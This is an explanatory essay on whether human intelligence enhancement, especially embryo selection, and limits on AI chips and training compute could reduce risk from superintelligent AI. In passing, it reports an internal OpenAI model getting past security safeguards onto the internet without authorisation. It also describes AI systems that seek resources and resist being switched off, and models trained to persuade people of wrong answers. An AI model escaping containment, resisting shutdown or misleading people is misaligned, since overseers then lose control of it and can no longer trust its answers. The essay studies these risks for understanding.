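# Human enhancement and limits on computing as ways to reduce AI risk

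## What is being proposed, and what does it assume about AI?

Most work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) deals with how engineers train, test and constrain AI systems. A smaller group of proposals would instead change the society around those systems. Some would make people more intelligent, so that humanity is better able to deal with AI risk. Others would restrict the specialised computer chips that AI depends on. Governments might limit chip production, cap the computing power a developer may use to train one AI system, or monitor where chips are and how they are used. Writers on AI risk have discussed both approaches since at least the early 2010s, and by the end of 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies were calling for limits of their own.

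Human enhancement and limits on computing make sense as ways to reduce AI risk only under a particular view of what AI could become. Anyone who thinks of AI as ordinary software will find them far out of proportion.

### Why some researchers expect danger

That view concerns superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every cognitive task. The classic argument about it appears in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a survey by Kaj Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across many domains, and described two ways it could gain power over people.

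In the gradual version, firms hand work to machines because machines do it more cheaply, and then hand over decisions too. After some years, nobody can do without the machines, even if they no longer follow instructions. In the sudden version, an AI that is good at designing AI produces a better one, which designs a better one still, or a breakthrough in software lets the world's existing computers run thousands or millions of AIs at once. Researchers call this spare computing power a hardware overhang.

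Powerful machines would do no harm if they worked towards what people want. The argument that other goals would be dangerous draws on the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and an agent can't pursue its goal once it has been switched off. So a capable AI with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and protect itself, and humans could lose out to it even if it bore them no ill will. The most extreme danger is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

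Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. It is hard partly because developers train modern systems by rewarding good results, rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and only find out afterwards what the systems have learned. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, but did not make the answers more accurate. These failures were harmless, but the worry is that the same gap between what training rewards and what designers mean could cause harm in a system able to outmanoeuvre the people who would correct it.

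Writing the goal down more carefully may not help. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that a machine told to maximise the satisfaction of human preferences might alter people's brains so that their desires became easy to satisfy. They also point out that a safe AI in one laboratory does not by itself protect anybody from an unsafe AI in another. Nearly all powerful AIs have to be safe, or something has to stop the unsafe ones from doing great damage, which explains why people would consider measures on the scale of a civilisation.

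Many informed people reject at least one step of this argument. Among the critics in the survey, Drew McDermott pointed out that there are no good examples of algorithms that could improve indefinitely. The physicist David Deutsch argued that human minds are already universal reasoners, so computers could at best speed up the experiments that test our theories. Others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour before it does serious harm. By contrast, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. His figure is a personal judgement with no record of past cases to support it, and other experts' judgements differ enormously.

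Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, objects to treating the risk as a fixed probability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that its size depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. If he is right, the useful question about any measure is how much it changes the risk, and people can ask that without agreeing on how large the risk was to begin with.

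### How developers make a model, and why they need so many chips

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The parameters are set by training, in which the model predicts the next fragment of text, or token, in a huge body of writing. An algorithm compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters so that later predictions improve slightly. This repeats over trillions of tokens, and further training on worked problems and human feedback follows. The stage that uses the most computing takes weeks or months, and leading developers run it on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in large data centres. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

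Compute is the usual word for the computing power that goes into training a model or running it. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single step of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb gives the total for a training run:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × (parameters in use) × (tokens)

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Producing the model's guess takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more.

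MAI-Thinking-1, a model described in a technical report by Microsoft AI (2026), gives a sense of the scale. It has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion of them on any one token. Its main training stage processed 30 trillion tokens on 8,192 Nvidia GB200-generation chips. At roughly six FLOP per active parameter per token, that stage took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single Nvidia H100, the standard yardstick for AI hardware, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and would need about 200 years of continuous running to do the same computation.

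Runs larger than that are no longer rare. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement against superintelligence cites an estimate that, as of 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4. Outsiders have to infer such counts. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, reviewed the releases of companies with enough hardware for large runs. For lesser-known laboratories, it searched tables of test scores for models that did at least as well as the weaker ones already on its list.

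This demand for chips makes hardware a tempting place to intervene. Anyone can copy software in seconds, but chips are physical objects, and very few firms can make the best ones. As MIRI points out, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them in its factories (fabs), using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. A government that wanted to estimate how much AI would be possible next year could start by counting the chips that leave a few fabs.

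Capability depends less closely on training compute than that picture suggests. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. A finished model can also do better on hard problems when given more compute to work on them, and developers can use little compute to train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Limits on training compute therefore assume that capability will depend on it closely enough, and for long enough, to make the limits worth enforcing.

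### Two families of proposal and an early verdict on each

Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* mainly to sort proposals for dealing with that risk. It was first a technical report in 2013, and *Physica Scripta* published a later version online in December 2014, dated 2015. The survey separates measures for society at large from measures that constrain an AI from outside, such as confinement, and measures that build safety into its design. The measures for society include "enhance human capabilities" and, under the heading of relinquishing technology, "restrict hardware". The two families of proposals discussed here come from those entries. The first raises human ability to handle AI, and the second slows or stops AI by limiting chips, training or unmonitored computing.

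The case for enhancement in 2014 was that people might improve fast enough to keep up with AI, or that smarter people might solve problems we can't solve now, including AI risk. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the most promising method was mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer of the information in a brain to a computer. An uploaded research team could run far faster than ordinary humans and so have more time to work on safety. Sotala and Yampolskiy judged that enhancement could "somewhat" reduce the risk and might give people more time, but that AI would probably outpace uploaded minds eventually, and that research on uploading might produce AGI before it produced an upload. They also noted that better problem-solving would make dangerous technologies easier to develop.

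Sotala and Yampolskiy's discussion of enhancement does not cover genetic methods, such as choosing among embryos from in vitro fertilisation or editing DNA that children inherit, which are prominent in present-day proposals. Nobody can copy a living brain or run it at a thousand times its normal speed, and Sotala and Yampolskiy expected the biological part of any enhanced mind to hold it back. Genetic methods therefore offer little hope of keeping up with superintelligence. The remaining hope is that more able people would get alignment right before anyone builds superintelligence.

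The survey cites two writers on restricting hardware. Anthony Berglas wanted governments to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones, because he expected computers to match the human brain very soon. Estimates of the brain's capacity differed a thousandfold, from 10¹⁴ operations a second (the roboticist Hans Moravec) to around 10¹⁷ (Bostrom), and the fastest supercomputer of 2012 fell within that range. Berglas later said he no longer believed such a restriction could work. The essayist Gwern Branwen's argument has lasted better. He argued that progress in chips depends on a few expensive, centralised fabrication plants, which regulators can find easily and nobody could build in secret.

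Sotala and Yampolskiy did not consider relinquishment viable, and they included both hardware limits and a ban on AGI in that category. They knew of no case in which humanity had permanently given up a general, multi-use technology, and no theoretical reason to expect that it would. This argument concerns permanent abandonment, so it doesn't cover every hardware limit. A cap that lasts ten years, or one that spares most uses of chips, looks more like regulation, which they supported, though they doubted that states would agree on it or be able to enforce it. They also discussed monitoring under regulation, and called large-scale surveillance ethically problematic and politically unlikely.

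The 2014 paper repeated a view from several earlier writers that AGI needs much less infrastructure than a nuclear weapon and would be far easier to develop unnoticed. Some training runs now use tens of thousands of chips, which is hard to reconcile with that view, although future AI may need fewer.

### Why both ideas came back, and how to judge them

In 2026 AI improved quickly and its developers had trouble containing it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability so that work on the risks could keep up. In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI (Global News, *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*). AI systems still cannot build their successors without people, but this help is a step towards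 the loop of self-improvement that the sudden version of the danger depends on.

An internal OpenAI model got past security safeguards and onto the internet without authorisation. The company then paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI failed to contain the model even though it was not superintelligent.

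OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued more broadly on 30 November that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*). The gap between superintelligence and people could be limited by making people more capable or by restricting AI, and Altman and Brockman want to restrict AI. This approach has also entered politics. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, described a bill for a permanent ban in the United States, and Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

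The other course is to make people more intelligent. According to *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a 2025 book on the danger of superintelligence, alignment is probably solvable in principle but looks far beyond what today's researchers could manage on the first critical try. More intelligent humans might have a chance, and other humans could mostly follow their motives and reasoning.

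Human enhancement and limits on computing face the same four tests. A measure must lower the risk, and either kind could raise it: cleverer people might build dangerous AI sooner, and a limit that ended abruptly might release a large stock of unused chips. It must also work in time. A child from an embryo that parents choose in 2026 will reach the age of a young researcher around 2050, while a government could in principle order a cap on training much sooner. The third test is the measure's drawbacks, which include expense, lost privacy and delayed medical advances. The fourth is who bears them, since it is often not the person who decides. It may be a child who had no say in her parents' choice of embryo, or a country that has no AI industry and now may never build one.

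## Would more intelligent people make AI safer or more dangerous?

Human intelligence amplification (HIA) would probably help people solve alignment, but it would probably also help them build dangerous AI sooner. The dispute is about which it would help more. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who now works on enhancement, explains why he expects it to reduce existential risk from AI. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he lists every reason he could think of why it might increase that risk. He thinks many of those reasons are wrong or overstated, but says some give him pause.

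Benson-Tilsen considers a large increase in intelligence, perhaps 30 or 50 IQ points, available to anyone who wants it. He assumes that AGI will kill everyone unless somebody solves alignment first, and that alignment is extremely difficult. Readers who doubt either assumption will see less at stake on both sides of the question.

### The case for smarter people

The argument starts from the possibility that alignment is too hard for anyone now alive. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI compare today's researchers to alchemists, who thought they were learning to turn lead into gold and could not tell that they weren't. That kind of overconfidence usually does little harm, because the experiment fails and the scientist tries again. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a failed attempt at superintelligence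 would kill everybody, so the people who build it must be right the first time. They hope that researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein would catch their own rationalisations and stop expecting ideas to work when they don't. They cite Einstein as evidence that such thinking is possible, because he worked out general relativity from very little data. But he also spent his last decades on a unified theory of physics that never succeeded, so great ability doesn't guarantee good judgement about one's own ideas.

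Yudkowsky and Soares object to using an AI instead of enhanced humans to do the thinking. They argue that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They call humans "pre-aligned" and argue that a modestly enhanced person would have much the same brain and emotions as everyone else. They concede that a team of enhanced researchers might try to seize power, and as safeguards they propose choosing people who are visibly altruistic, enhancing them slowly and putting them in an institution with good incentives. The need for such safeguards suggests that "pre-aligned" is too strong a term. Ordinary human motives include ambition and greed, and people with ordinary human motives are building the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

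Benson-Tilsen argues that extra ability should favour safety. A developer who only wants a powerful AI can learn by trial and error, as long as the errors kill nobody. A developer who wants a safe one has to rely on theory, because the failures that matter most would be too deadly to learn from. New ideas should therefore help careful people more than reckless ones. The argument is weaker if researchers can learn a lot from less capable systems. They have learned something from experiments such as one in which an agent ignored a coin that had moved, but people disagree about how much of it will apply to superintelligence.

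Enhancement might help even if alignment stayed unsolved. If Anyone Builds It suggests that more capable people would design better treaties, policies and professional rules. Benson-Tilsen points out that nobody knows how to persuade almost everyone not to develop AGI for a hundred years, and that finding out is a hard intellectual problem. He also expects smarter leaders of AI research to see the danger sooner, just as people used to exponential growth knew to be afraid early in a pandemic. Their colleagues would find it harder to dismiss warnings from many people who were obviously smarter than them.

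The limited evidence on this last point is discouraging. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with a record of accurate prediction) debated threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither group moved the other much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked forecasts on 38 short-term questions from the same exercise and found the two groups about equally accurate, so we can't use their records to decide whom to believe about AI. A reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145 and objected that almost none of them is trying to do anything about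 existential risk from AI. Others thought the figure too high, but the objection works just as well with one million. Either most of these people have never looked into the matter, or they have good reasons not to worry, or intelligence does little to help people see the danger.

Finally, Benson-Tilsen argues that if millions of brilliant people were already curing diseases and making energy cheap, there would be less reason to risk building AGI and less public excuse for doing so. That would weaken the public justification more than the private one, because a company that wants profits or a state that wants a military advantage would still want superintelligence.

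Yudkowsky and Soares would first shut down frontier AI development, and then give a large number of enhanced researchers years or decades to work on alignment. They do not expect enhanced researchers to win a race against the AI industry, and they see enhancement as one way to use the time a halt would provide.

### What the reversal test can and cannot show

Benson-Tilsen also offers a three-line "proof", though he admits it isn't really one. Making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the best. So making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

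The reasoning comes from *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), which proposes a way to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. The paper cites a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable supplies than others. About 60% of those with reliable power preferred to keep what they had, as did 58% of those with unreliable power. Only about 6% of each group chose the other group's service and price.

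In this test, someone who thinks it would be bad to raise some quantity considers whether it would also be bad to lower it. If they think it would, they are claiming that the present value is a local optimum, meaning that a small move in either direction makes things worse. Few points on a curve are local optima, so they need to explain why the present value is one.

That shifts the burden of proof without settling the question. Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to meet it. Evolution may already have found the best level, the drawbacks of making the change may be too great, the possible losses may outweigh the gains, or the benefits may go to people who would not otherwise exist and whom we have no duty to create. They argue that none of these succeeds against safe enhancement of intelligence. Larger brains, for instance, once made it harder to get enough food and made births more dangerous,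 but both problems have eased. The philosopher Steve Clarke disagrees in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016), arguing that they missed a way to meet the burden and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

The test is weaker still when the subject is AI. Bostrom and Ord asked whether enhancement would have good consequences overall, and few people believe that a less intelligent humanity would be better off overall. It is much more plausible that it would be safer from AI, because it would take longer to build any. Anyone who believes this rejects the first line of the proof, so the test doesn't count against their view. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu hold a similar view about science in general. According to Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, they think the growth of knowledge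 is already bad for us on the whole, because it raises the risk that we will die soon, and that cognitive enhancement would make matters worse.

Bostrom and Ord also concede in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. A change of 50 IQ points is large enough for this caveat to apply.

### The case against

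Benson-Tilsen places AI research on a rough scale from "Red" to "Blue". Red research takes ideas that already work and applies far more resources to them. It involves huge training runs, high salaries and a lot of publicity, and governments can find it by looking for the chips, electricity and heat of a large data centre. Blue research is theoretical work that people can do with ordinary computers and conversation, and a regulator would have trouble defining it. He thinks Red research is more likely to set off runaway self-improvement at any given moment, but that Blue research does more to bring AGI closer in the long run.

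Enhancement would directly speed up Blue research, which is short of ideas that are hard to come up with. Red research depends more on money and machines, but it can use money and status to recruit clever people, and it has kept attracting them despite years of warnings. Enhanced children would get the same job offers when they grew up. Regulation would benefit less than either kind of research, because it takes patient explanation, negotiation, and time for politicians to understand an unfamiliar danger, and most of the people who have to be persuaded are already adults who would get little enhancement themselves. Benson-Tilsen compares the possible result to tax evasion and media piracy, where evaders may outpace enforcers.

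If he is right, enhancement could also undermine limits on computing. Those limits mainly affect Red research, and a cap on compute would hold developers back less as theory improved. Yudkowsky and Soares want both a halt and enhancement, so they would have to keep the enhanced theorists from weakening the halt.

The same amount of talent may also help alignment less than it helps AI development. People improving an AI system can test whether a change worked, and a new training method can be useful in many existing designs. Benson-Tilsen argues that progress in alignment often consists of learning that an approach can't work. He compares it to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Mathematicians have shown that whole families of proof can't settle it. Newcomers who don't learn about such dead ends risk spending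 years on one, and a large group of newcomers will duplicate a lot of work.

He concludes that alignment benefits mainly from a few extraordinary people, whereas AI development also benefits from large numbers of moderately clever ones. This seems to weigh against enhancing everyone, but less so because an equal gain for all would multiply the number of extremely able people the most. If everybody gained 15 IQ points, the share of people above 115 would rise about threefold, from 16% to 50%, while the share above 145 would rise about seventeenfold, from 0.13% to 2.3%.

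Alignment may lack traits other than high IQ. Benson-Tilsen lists patience, humility and the habit of looking for flaws in one's own reasoning, which he thinks are less closely tied to IQ than technical skill is. Enhancement would probably target IQ because it is easy to measure. People might then become more capable without becoming wiser, which he likens to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. The first people to use a controversial technology might also be unusually willing to break rules, or might raise children who are. This is guesswork, as he would agree, but the hope that enhanced people will be unusually careful is at least as speculative.

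### Bostrom on speed and preparation

Bostrom took up the same problem in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he proposed a principle of differential technological development, which calls for slowing down technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that reduce it. He argued that even if somebody will invent any feasible technology sooner or later, as critics of such steering often say, it still matters when, by whom and in what circumstances. For example, a vaccine is more useful before an epidemic than after it.

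A related idea comes from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. *Differential intellectual progress*, an Alignment Forum entry on their concept, points out that safe AGI requires knowing both how to build AGI and how to make it safe, while unsafe AGI requires knowing only how to build it. Research that brings AGI closer therefore adds to the danger unless safety research keeps up.

Bostrom also separated state risks from step risks. A state risk grows with the time people spend exposed to it, as the chance of an asteroid strike or a nuclear war does. A step risk comes with a particular transition and ends when the transition does. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, and running across twice as fast doesn't halve it. Bostrom thought the arrival of superintelligence might be a step risk. If so, the speed of progress matters mainly because it affects how well prepared people are when superintelligence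 arrives. He judged present state risks low enough that a ten-year delay would add little danger and might allow useful preparation. Kenzi Amodei questioned that judgement in *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on the book. She appealed to the "Great Filter", the unknown obstacle that would explain why we see no alien civilisations. If the obstacle lies ahead of us, waiting may be more dangerous than it looks.

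Enhancement would shorten the time before superintelligence and make that time more productive. Bostrom noted that speeding up literally everything would change only when things happened. Enhancement therefore helps only if it speeds up preparation more than it speeds up the danger, and he thought this depended on the kind of problem. Suppose a new weapon gave every future war a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation. Nations would need long experience of living together to stop fighting, and greater intelligence would mostly make the weapon arrive sooner. Controlling superintelligence, by contrast, seemed to him to require foresight and theory. Nobody could practise on a real superintelligence, so talent would matter more than time. More capable societies would also be more likely to notice the problem. On balance, he tentatively favoured enhancement.

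Benson-Tilsen starts his case against from much the same premise as Bostrom, that alignment offers few useful experiments. Bostrom concluded that intelligence therefore matters more, while Benson-Tilsen concludes that extra intelligence has less to work with. Both could be partly right, since a field might need genius to advance at all and still advance slowly with it. The premise has also become less secure since 2014, because researchers now run many alignment experiments on working AI systems. If those experiments teach them what they need to know, time and computing power may matter more than genius.

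### The race in numbers

A simple model shows what the two sides would have to measure. The numbers are invented. Suppose that uncontrollable AI arrives at random at an average rate *a*, and that a lasting solution arrives at random at an average rate *b*. Whichever comes first decides the outcome. Then:

probability that danger comes first = a / (a + b)

| Illustration | a | b | Danger comes first |
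|---|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Danger 20% faster, solution 50% faster | 2.4 | 1.5 | 62% |
| Danger 50% faster, solution 20% faster | 3 | 1.2 | 71% |
| Both twice as fast | 4 | 2 | 67% |

Doubling both rates halves the expected wait but doesn't change the odds, as with Bostrom's universal accelerator. Only the relative speed-up affects them. The arguments above give reasons to expect it to go in one direction or the other, but neither side has measured or estimated its size.

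In the model, the effect of enhancement also depends heavily on timing. Suppose the first arrival is 20 years away on average without enhancement, and enhanced people make no difference for 25 years. The chance that the race is still undecided by then is e^(−25/20), or about 29%. Enhancement now lowers the danger from 67% to 65% in the favourable case, rather than to 62%, and raises it to 68% in the unfavourable case, rather than to 71%. A pause in AI development would make enhanced people more likely to arrive in time to affect the outcome, for better or worse.

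## How far could human intelligence be raised, and how soon?

Nobody has raised human intelligence by close to the 30 to 50 IQ points that Benson-Tilsen has in mind. The one genetic method that parents can already buy, embryo selection, would add a few points on average. Methods that might add dozens of points depend on laboratory steps that nobody has completed with human cells, and a child born through any of them would still need 20 to 25 years to grow up and train. Some other methods would avoid that wait by changing or copying adult brains, but so far they have either done little for reasoning in healthy people or not worked at all.

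### What choosing among embryos can do

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and doctors transfer one at a time to the womb. For embryo selection, a laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score. The score is based on genome-wide association studies, in which researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people to find variants that are slightly more common among those who do well. Each variant has a tiny effect, so the score adds the effects together, and the parents choose the embryo with the highest total.

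A short formula gives the average benefit, compared with picking an embryo at random:

expected gain ≈ E(n) × r × σ/√2

Here *n* is the number of embryos, and E(n) is the expected value of the best of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). E(n) is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The correlation between the score and the trait is *r*, so *r*² is the share of the variation between people that the score captures. The standard deviation of IQ, σ, is 15 points. The √2 is there because embryos from the same couple are siblings, and scores among siblings have half the variance of scores in the population.

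With ten embryos and a score that captures 10% of the variation, *r* is 0.316 and the gain is 1.54 × 0.316 × 10.6, or about 5 points. If the score captured 50%, the gain would be about 11.5 points.

| Share of variation captured (*r*²) | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 20% | 5.5 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

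Extra embryos bring sharply diminishing returns. Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten raises the gain in intelligence by about 60%. A couple with ten embryos would get the same improvement if the genetic score captured 27% of the variation in intelligence instead of 10%.

The bottom row matches the best-known early estimate, by Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. They simulated ten million couples and found an average gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. They assumed selection could work on a spread of 7.5 points among siblings, which is what the formula gives for a score that captures half of all variation in IQ. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, that was cautious because the real spread among siblings is probably 7 to 11 points. But it was generous about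 the score, since no score in 2014 was nearly that good. Even so, Shulman and Bostrom expected selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years.

Five years later, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) tried the calculation with real scores in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*. They took the genomes of 919 young Greek men whose cognitive ability had been tested, paired them at random and simulated the embryos that each pair could produce. The simulation used only DNA, so it didn't matter that all of them were men. Their score captured 4.3% of the variation in IQ. Choosing the best of ten embryos gained about 3 points, and choosing the best of five, the typical yield of an IVF cycle, gained about 2.5. The formula gives similar gains of 3.4 and 2.6. They slightly underestimated the gain from very large numbers of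 embryos because they used a simplified version of the formula. They put the gain from a thousand embryos at 1.7 times the gain from ten, but the exact values of E(n) give 2.1 times.

These are averages, and any one child can turn out very differently. Karavani and colleagues considered a favourable case in which the score captured 15% of the variation in IQ and the parents' traits improved the prediction as much as possible. The chosen child of average parents would have an expected IQ of 106, but the 95% range ran from 88 to 125, with about a one in four chance of an IQ below the population average. They also looked at height in 28 large families whose children had already grown up. As Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reported, the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in seven families and shorter than the family average in five,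 although scores for height are much more accurate than scores for IQ.

Couples also lose part of the gain in the clinic. The best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant, so they have to use the second or third best. Older women produce fewer embryos, and parents who also select against disease give up some of the IQ gain. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern Branwen modelled these losses with data on two groups of IVF patients. With the best score available in 2016, choosing among ten embryos would add about 3 points before these losses, but he estimated that real patients would gain only 0.4 to 0.7.

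Small average gains would also produce few of the exceptionally able people whom alignment may need. Americans have about 3.6 million babies a year, roughly 100,000 of them through IVF. If IQ follows a normal distribution, about 4,900 of those babies will have an IQ above 145. A gain of 5 points for every IVF baby would add about 250, or 5%. IVF would have to become far more common for selection to do much more than that, and Branwen doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use it.

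### How well the scores tell siblings apart

A score can predict well among unrelated people and still be poor at ranking one couple's embryos. If a variant happens to be common in a region with good schools, people who carry it will do better in tests, even if it does nothing in the brain. Parents' genes can also affect how they bring up their children, so a child's DNA partly predicts the home the child grew up in. *Questions and answers on our paper*, by the Carmi Lab group behind the 2019 simulations, explains that neither kind of information helps to tell siblings apart, because they share ancestry and parents. People also tend to marry others like themselves, which makes a score look better in the population than it is within a family.

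Researchers can measure the problem by comparing adult siblings. If the sibling with the higher genetic score also tends to do better on tests, the score reflects something that embryo selection could use. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that this check matters most for embryo-screening companies, because they sell only comparisons within a family.

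The highest published figure for *r* comes from a company with a commercial score for cognitive ability. Its researchers tested the score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health study, after excluding those siblings from the data used to build it. Among unrelated people, the score accounted for 16.4% of the variation in a short reasoning test, a correlation of about 0.41. When the researchers compared siblings, the figure corresponding to *r* fell only to 0.36. It rose to about 0.45, or 20% of the variation, after they corrected for the noise in a 13-question test of ability and combined the result with a smaller one from 736 pairs of American children. In the formula, 0.45 gives about 7 points from ten embryos and 5.5 from five, before any losses in the clinic. Without the correction for noise, ten embryos would give about 6.

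The correction is standard, and it is the right one for estimating a gain in ability rather than in marks on a short test. But outsiders can't check the score, because the company kept its method and the weights of the variants secret. The journal that published the work acknowledged that nobody else could verify the accuracy figures. The company could allow a convincing independent test without giving up its secrets by scoring the DNA of siblings whose test results it had never seen and letting somebody else compare the scores with the results.

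Evidence from researchers with no commercial interest supports a smaller gain. Before the company's result, no published score had explained more than about 10% of the variation in cognitive ability, even among unrelated people. If such a score kept 80% of its correlation within families, using it to select among ten embryos would gain about 4 points. In 2022 Laurence Howe and colleagues compared the effects of genetic variants in 178,086 siblings with those in the wider population, and found that the effects on cognitive ability were smaller among siblings. Another data set has also shown a larger drop than the company reports. The geneticist's blog post *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* put the upper limit for ten embryos at about 6 points. That limit is too low if the company is right, but for now the evidence better supports a gain of 3 to 5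 points.

Families without European ancestry would gain less, because most of the people in the underlying studies have European ancestry. Many variants in a score have no effect themselves, but people tend to inherit them with a nearby variant that does. Those pairings differ between populations, as does the frequency of each variant. The company found that its score had 66% of its usual effect among African American children and 59% among East Asian American children, although the second group included only 136 children. At 66%, a gain of 7 points would become less than 5. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening*, an article on regulation, also says that scores in general predict best in people who resemble those in the original studies.

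No child from an embryo chosen for intelligence has grown up and taken an IQ test, so every estimate of the gain so far comes from simulations or from siblings whose parents didn't select embryos. For this reason, *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, still describes polygenic embryo screening as experimental. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, from 2026, reports warnings from professional societies that it isn't ready for clinical use.

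### Hundreds of eggs, and several generations in a dish

The main limit on ordinary embryo selection is the number of eggs. Doctors can't safely collect many more in one cycle than they do now, but laboratories might one day grow them. A technician would turn a woman's skin cells into stem cells, which can become any type of cell in the body, then multiply the stem cells and turn them into eggs. With 500 embryos and the company's figure of 0.45, the formula gives a gain of about 14 points. Each embryo would add to the cost of testing, and Branwen expects the cost to exceed the benefit somewhere in the hundreds of embryos.

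Another proposal is to choose chromosomes before they combine in an embryo. People have two copies of each chromosome and pass on a mixture of the two. An embryo usually gets some favorable chromosomes and some unfavorable ones, which largely cancel out, so even the best of ten embryos is only moderately above average. If a laboratory could use the same score to choose the better copy of every chromosome from both parents, the gain would be about 25 points. Branwen's own estimate is about 30. But reading the DNA of a sperm or egg normally destroys it, and nobody has a practical way to assemble a chosen set of chromosomes.

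Iterated embryo selection goes furthest. Shulman first described it in 2009, and he and Bostrom developed it in their 2014 paper. It has four steps:

1. Test a number of embryos and choose those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, within about six months.
3. Combine the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large enough.

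Ten generations of iterated embryo selection might take five years, because nobody would be born until the end, whereas a cattle breeder has to wait for each generation to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos could gain up to about 65 IQ points over five rounds and up to about 130 over ten, with diminishing returns. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) suggested that, apart from copying a brain onto a computer, this might be the only way to amplify intelligence enough to change humanity's odds with AI.

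Those larger figures call for a lot of caution. IQ ranks people against one another, and an IQ of 230 would be rarer than one person in all of history, so the number has no clear meaning. Polygenic scores are built from data on people within the normal range, and they assume that the effects of variants add up. Nobody knows whether that holds for a combination of variants that no human has ever had. Farm animals show that selection can take a trait far outside its original range. A 2005 strain of meat chicken grew to about four times the weight of a 1957 strain on the same feed. But fast-growing chickens often have leg and heart problems, so such selection can also do harm. Each round of selection in humans would also lose some useful variants by chance and weaken the link between the markers in the score and the variants that affect intelligence.

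Crossing one couple's embryos with each other would be severe inbreeding, so the process needs many donors. The final embryos would have only a weak genetic connection to the people who raised them. Branwen guessed that the first such embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million to produce. That cost could be spread over many children, but only if many parents wanted embryos barely related to them.

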